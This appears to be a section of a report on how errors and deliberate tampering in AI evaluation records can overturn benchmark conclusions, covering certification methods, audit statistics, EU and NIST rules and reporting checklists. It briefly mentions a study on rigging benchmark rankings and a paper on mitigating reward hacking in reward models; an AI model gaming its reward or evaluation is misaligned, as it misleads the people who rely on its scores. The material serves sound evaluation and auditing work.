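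An influence search that finds a small damaging set proves that the ranking is fragile, provided the analyst refits the model to check. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) refit the model for all nine of their datasets, and the leader changed every time. A search that finds no such set doesn't prove that the ranking is robust, as they acknowledge in an appendix. The paper nevertheless describes MT-Bench as robust to the removal of 1% of its votes, and its only evidence is that the search found no set that small. A search can be far off, since the count that Oyarhoseini and colleagues reached for WebDev Arena was ten times the earlier study's.

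Searches can fail on much simpler models too. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on linear regression, sometimes with a single explanatory variable. Many missed small sets of records whose removal would have reversed the result. The only method to pass all their tests repeatedly removed the most influential record and refitted the model. That makes it the best choice for a search, but it still can't certify that a conclusion is robust.

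Any set of changes that overturns a conclusion gives an upper limit on the number needed, but certifying that the conclusion is robust requires a lower limit. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) presents algorithms that compute both limits, because searches on real data had often overestimated the number of removals needed. However, *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) reports that its methods found no useful lower limit for two real datasets, on incarceration and GDP.

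The difficulty also depends on how a benchmark combines its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) considers a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's tasks to bring it to the top of the ranking. Some benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, the average share of competitors that a model beats on each task. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, though the problem can still be solved exactly for particular benchmarks. Ranking by mean win rate also makes this kind of rigging harder on BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models. The typical model would have to train on 22 tasks to come first by mean win rate, compared with 13 to come first by average score.

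### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* can certify a conclusion even when the procedure behind it is too complicated for an exact count. The evaluator makes many copies of the record, flips each entry with probability q, computes the conclusion in each copy, and takes the majority result as the official conclusion. If the majority is large, it is guaranteed to stay the same unless an adversary changes more than a certain number of entries in the record.

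In the worked example with q = 10%, B is ahead in about 0.8% of copies. Changing one entry of the original record can make any given copy at most (1 − q)/q = 9 times as likely. The share of copies with B ahead can therefore rise to at most 7.2%, which leaves the majority result unchanged. Changing two entries could multiply the share by up to 81, to about 65%, so the guarantee covers only one changed entry.

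Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority is safe against r chosen flips if

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With p = 99.2% and q = 10%, this is −3.45/−3.52 = 0.98, which rounds down to zero. An exact version of the bound takes more computation and certifies roughly twice as many flips. Here it certifies one flip, the same as the argument above and far fewer than the 40 changes that a simple count certifies. The bound is so low because it holds for every procedure with a yes/no result, including one that depends on just two entries.

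More noise helps as long as the majority remains large:

| Flip rate q | Certified flips if p = 99% | Certified flips if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 |
| 40% | 19 | 34 |

In the worked example, flipping 40% of the verdicts would leave A tied or ahead in only about 65% of copies, so the formula would certify nothing. Smoothing is more promising for a leaderboard whose leader is far ahead. If 1,000 copies with 40% of the votes flipped all had the same leader, p would be at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the certificate would cover 27 chosen flips.

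Rosenfeld and colleagues built the method for classifiers trained on labels that an adversary may have altered. The conclusion they certify is the classifier's prediction for one test example. Each copy would require training a new classifier, so they used a linear model, for which they could calculate a bound on p directly. They tested the method on telling dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images. For over 99% of the test images, changing 23 or fewer training labels was enough to alter an ordinary network's prediction. The smoothed classifier's predictions were certified to stay correct with up to 23 labels changed for 81.3% of the test images.

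Recent work has applied smoothing to AI models themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws on it for reward models, which score responses during training. No one seems to have applied it yet to leaderboards or other evaluation records, though the mathematics would allow it.

The main drawback is that the certificate applies to the smoothed procedure, which can reach a different conclusion from the ordinary one. In the earlier example of 870 passes in 1,000 and a pass mark of 85%, nearly all copies with 5% noise fall below the mark, so smoothing would certify a failure for a system that passes on the stored record. The evaluator can fix this by lowering the mark to 81.5% for the copies. A Bradley-Terry ranking with uneven pairings has no such simple correction, because random votes can change the expected order.

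Smoothing can also destroy the performance it is meant to protect. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that an LLM trained on clean data did no better than guessing once noise was added to its inputs. Models trained with the same noise had certified accuracies of 68% to 100%.

### What passing an audit can establish

Auditors often choose each test case in light of the previous results, which invalidates ordinary statistical tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, handle this with two opposed hypotheses:

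- The *model's hypothesis* is that the system reaches a target score on every group of inputs above a minimum size, which was 5% of all inputs in their experiments.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy will lead to a group below the target within a set budget of test cases.

The system fails if there is strong evidence against the model's hypothesis and passes if there is strong evidence against the auditor's. The measure of evidence is again a gambler's wealth. If the target is 80% and the auditor bets that a group's true score is 60%, each wrong response doubles the wealth (0.4/0.2) and each right one multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6/0.8). Ten wrong responses in 20 cases raise it to 58, which is above the threshold of 20, so the system fails at the 5% level, however the auditor chose the cases.

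Passing a system takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can pass a good system before the budget runs out more often than the test's permitted error rate, here 5%. This is because an auditor who is still learning might find a failing group in the next few cases.

A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failing group. If the strategy were certain to find one eventually, a pass would show that no such group exists, but only as the budget grows without limit. In an experiment with science questions, the researchers gave a simulated system a weakness in chemistry. Audits using strategies fixed in advance often passed the flawed system, while an auditor who knew where to look needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to fail it.

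They also audited a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which category a case belonged to.

The method guards against selective testing, but it assumes the scores are correct. If a judge fails 10% of right answers and never passes a wrong one, a group with a true score of 85% has an expected recorded score of 76.5%. The system could then miss a target of 80% because of the judge's errors.

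### What no certificate covers

A certificate is reliable only if it covers the kind of corruption actually in the data. Khosravi and Huo simulated two equally good models and changed one model's first 20 losses to wins. They wrongly certified that model as better in 94% of runs when they used their certificate for forged records, and in at most 5% when they used the one for altered records.

Shared errors can invalidate a certificate even when the noise rate stays the same. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being flipped, Bernstein's inequality guarantees that B catches up with A in at most 0.23% of copies. Suppose instead that a faulty template flips whole blocks of 20 verdicts on the same model, with a 5% chance for each block. B then overtakes A in about 10% of copies. The exact count of 40 changes remains valid, but three bad blocks among A's verdicts can exceed it.

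A certificate also can't show that the test measured the right thing. Khosravi and Huo used results from HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, which had tested GPT-5.1 with its default setting, where reasoning is off. GPT-5.1 scored 57.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.3% for GPT-5. Other models' leads over GPT-5.1 had the strongest certificates on that benchmark, surviving up to 279 forged questions. Those certificates are valid for the setting HELM used, but they don't show how GPT-5.1 compares with those models when its reasoning is on.

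## Reporting the test and judging one done by others

Most rules and guidance on AI robustness concern errors a system encounters while running, such as faulty inputs or failing equipment. Few deal with errors in the records that evaluators use to judge the system, so a company can comply with nearly all the rules and guidance without checking whether its evaluation results depend on a few wrong labels.

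### What current rules cover

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, for example through backups and fail-safe plans (European Commission, *Article 15*). Another paragraph of the article covers attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Both paragraphs concern the system itself, not the records of its evaluation.

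Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and wrong labels in the test data would distort that figure. Article 15 has no rule for this. Article 10 requires testing data to be as free of errors as possible, but it doesn't require providers to find out how the remaining errors affect the result.

These requirements don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI in products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2, 2028. Once the requirements apply, according to Owotogbe and colleagues, a breach could cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

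The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. An international standard on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already exists, but it covers formal methods for proving how a neural network responds to changed inputs.

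The amendment does help fairness auditors, who have no group records to recheck without sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Providers of high-risk systems could already process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended this permission to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft, AI 800-2, that was open for comment until March 31, 2026. The draft uses "robustness" in the same sense as Article 15. In their comments on the draft, Princeton University researchers quote a passage that lists robustness among the "behavioral properties of models".

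A companion document, AI 800-3, recommends a family of statistical models for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark results. NIST illustrates them with data from 22 language models. These statistical models normally treat each recorded pass or fail as correct, so a question with a wrong answer key looks like a difficult one. A newer draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, was open for comment until October 6 (NIST, 2026).

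The guidance closest to this subject is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It advises evaluators to validate judges, keep logs, check the grader for bias, document any problems they find, and decide whether to rerun the affected part. It also recommends using the same graders for every model, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as Fiedler's experiment with two small models showed. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers no method for testing whether a conclusion would hold despite the errors. New York City's Local Law 144 legally requires auditors to report how many people have no group data.

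### Requirements for a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues set out to list what any robustness audit should cover. They searched for academic studies published since 2019, screened 2,890 records, kept 74 and derived 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 people who worked in AI or related fields rated each requirement from 1 to 5. Of all the ratings, 81% were 4 or 5, and every requirement had at least 70% support. Two respondents pointed out that the list omitted components supplied by other companies, so the researchers added a 44th requirement.

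The ratings are only weak evidence that the list would improve audits. At least four in five respondents had no more than three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and more than half were under 25. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. For now they are most useful as a checklist of what an auditor should state:

- **Scope:** the claim under audit, the parts of the system it covers, the kinds of disturbance and failure considered, the assumptions, and anything left out, with the reason.
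- **Conditions:** the circumstances of each test, the measure used and the result that counts as acceptable. The conclusion then applies only to those circumstances.
- **Trade-offs:** any other property that may get worse as robustness improves, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy or cost, with a comparison before and after the change.

Nearly all the requirements concern the system's behavior, but one concerns data quality. It requires auditors to check for wrong labels, duplicates and missing values, and to explain how any defects affect the conclusion. This requirement had the second-highest support, at 87.5%.

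The checklist's three items also apply to a test of the record. The scope is the conclusion and the record behind it, and the conditions are the form and rate of the noise. One trade-off is that correcting for a judge's errors removes bias but widens the confidence interval. Owotogbe and colleagues also want auditors to disclose who selected and paid them, and what they could not inspect. For example, an auditor who received only final scores should say so.

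### A model statement

The following statement describes an invented audit of two medical question-answering tools, Alder and Birch:

> Alder answered 850 of 1,000 questions correctly and Birch 815. The auditors tested the conclusion "Alder's score is higher". Two physicians rechecked 300 randomly chosen verdicts and found 12 errors (4%; 95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%), with no visible clustering by tool, topic or direction. The auditors then made 10,000 copies of the 2,000 verdicts, flipped each verdict in each copy independently with a probability of 6.9%, and recalculated the scores. Alder lost its lead in 44 copies (0.44%; upper limit 0.59%). This result covers random errors only. Someone who chose which verdicts to change could erase the lead with 35 changes (1.75% of the verdicts).

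The limit of 0.59% holds with 95% confidence overall because the auditors injected noise at the upper end of the interval and allowed a 2.5% chance of error in the simulation.

The 0.44% covers only further errors on these 1,000 questions, so it is not the probability that Birch is the better tool. The auditors should also give a confidence interval for the lead, since other questions might have favored Birch. An appendix should contain the code, the random seeds and the results at every noise rate tested.

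### Checking someone else's report

A reviewer can check parts of such a statement with a calculator. Flipping 6.9% of the verdicts should reduce Alder's average lead from 35 questions to 35 × (1 − 0.138), or about 30, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.069 × 0.931), or about 11. With that average and standard deviation, the lead should disappear in about 0.4% of copies, which agrees with the reported result. If the report had given 0.01% or 10%, the reviewer could reasonably suspect a mistake in the code or a different form of noise.

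The most common defects are visible without any calculation:

| Defect | How it shows in the report | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The noise rate has no source | "We assumed 5% noise" | A random recheck, with the number of entries checked, the errors found and the interval |
| There was only one random draw | One new score or rank for each noise rate, with no measure of spread | At least 1,000 copies at each rate, with the reversal rate and its upper limit |
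| A random test serves as proof against manipulation | "Tamper-proof" or "secure", supported only by random flips | The smallest known number of chosen changes that reverses the conclusion, and a list of who could edit the record |
| The report gives the stability of a ranking, but the decision depends on a pass mark | A high Kendall's tau, with nothing about the mark | How often each system switches between pass and fail, and the average shift in its score |
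| The report gives only a favorable noise rate | One reversal rate, at a round number | Results at the estimated rate, both ends of its interval and a much higher rate |
| The noise enters at the wrong stage | Separate errors for each model, although all share one answer key | A new run with errors in the entries where they really arise |
| The test assumes independence without checking it | No breakdown of the errors found | Errors sorted by template, topic, judge and system |

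A ranking can stay the same while decisions based on the scores change. Suppose four models have true accuracies of 95%, 92%, 89% and 86%, and the pass mark is 85%. With 5% symmetric noise, their expected scores are 90.5%, 87.8%, 85.1% and 82.4%. The order is the same and Kendall's tau is 1, but the fourth model fails on average and the third passes only about half the time.

Reviewers will probably have to ask whether a test used deliberately chosen errors as well as random ones. Zhu and colleagues compared their work with seven earlier studies of data quality in machine learning. Six of those studies corrupted their data, but none searched for the most harmful errors.

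The record itself is the most useful thing to request, because a reviewer who has it can run any missing test. If privacy or secrecy rules that out, four counts are often enough to check a comparison of two models on true/false questions: the questions both models got right, those only the first got right, those only the second got right, and those neither got right. With these counts, a reviewer can simulate independent errors in either the answer key or the verdicts, and find how many deliberately chosen changes it would take to reverse the result. The reviewer can't use them to look for errors that cluster by topic or template.

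### What to do when the test fails

A conclusion fails the test if its reversal rate is higher than the decision-maker can accept. The decision-maker should set that threshold before seeing the results, based on how serious a wrong decision would be. The right response to a failure depends on why the conclusion changed. More data will help if the scores in the copies scatter widely around the original score, but not if their average has moved across a pass mark. If the conclusion failed only the test with chosen changes, the best remedy is to control who can edit the record, for example by having an independent party store it.

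**The entries that matter most are worth rechecking.** In the true/false version of the worked example, checking the answer key for the 140 questions on which models A and B disagree removes every error that affects the comparison.

The earlier safety example needs a different selection of responses to recheck. The judge flagged 67 of 1,000 responses as harmful, which put the system above its 5% limit, but only 18 of the flags were right. People can recheck all 67, plus a random 300 of the 933 responses that the judge cleared. If they find no harmful ones among the 300, the 95% upper limit for the cleared group is 1%, or about 9 responses. The total is then at most 27 in 1,000, so 367 checks are enough to show that the system met the limit on this set. Even if the sample included both harmful responses that the judge missed, the upper limit for the full set would be below 4%.

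The rule for choosing which entries to recheck must treat the competitors equally, and the checkers should not know which system a correction would help. Suppose the verdicts in the worked example have 5% symmetric noise, and A's developer rechecks only A's 160 failures. About 44 of those should have been passes, and correcting them raises A's lead from 40 items to 84. The true lead is about 44, because B's failures include a similar number of mistakes that nobody corrected.

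After any recheck, the analyst should run the test again, either leaving the checked entries fixed or flipping them at the checkers' own error rate. Unchecked entries still flip at the original rate.

**Collect more data.** For two models whose scores differ by a share d of the items, the number of items that brings the reversal rate down to a chosen level is about

n = 2ρ(1 − ρ)z² / ((1 − 2ρ)²d²),

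where z is 1.645 for a reversal rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%. With a gap of four percentage points and 20% noise in the verdicts, this gives about 1,500 items for 5% and 3,000 for 1%. The formula assumes that the gap will be the same on the new items and that the errors are independent. It doesn't allow for sampling error, so the evaluator may need still more items to show that one model is better in general.

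**Widening the decision margin.** Suppose the pass mark is 85%, and a judge accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would score 86.5% on average, so the pass mark for recorded scores should be at least 86.5%. If the recheck can't rule out that the judge accepts 17% of wrong answers, the mark should be about 87.6%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

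With a wider margin, some good systems fail. If the judge's true rate is 10%, a system with a true accuracy of 86% has an expected score of 87.4% and narrowly misses the higher mark. Rejecting such a system may be acceptable if it is a medical tool but wasteful if it sorts email. The report should state this trade-off, and the evaluator should set the margin before seeing which systems it would exclude.

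If better data would cost more than a wrong choice, the evaluator can report that the test did not show which system is better, and the buyer can choose by price or speed. The systems may not be equally good, since a larger test might still show a difference that matters. A pass/fail decision needs a third result, "unresolved", and a rule, set in advance, for what happens next. For a safety test, the cautious rule is to withhold approval until someone has rechecked enough of the record to settle the result.
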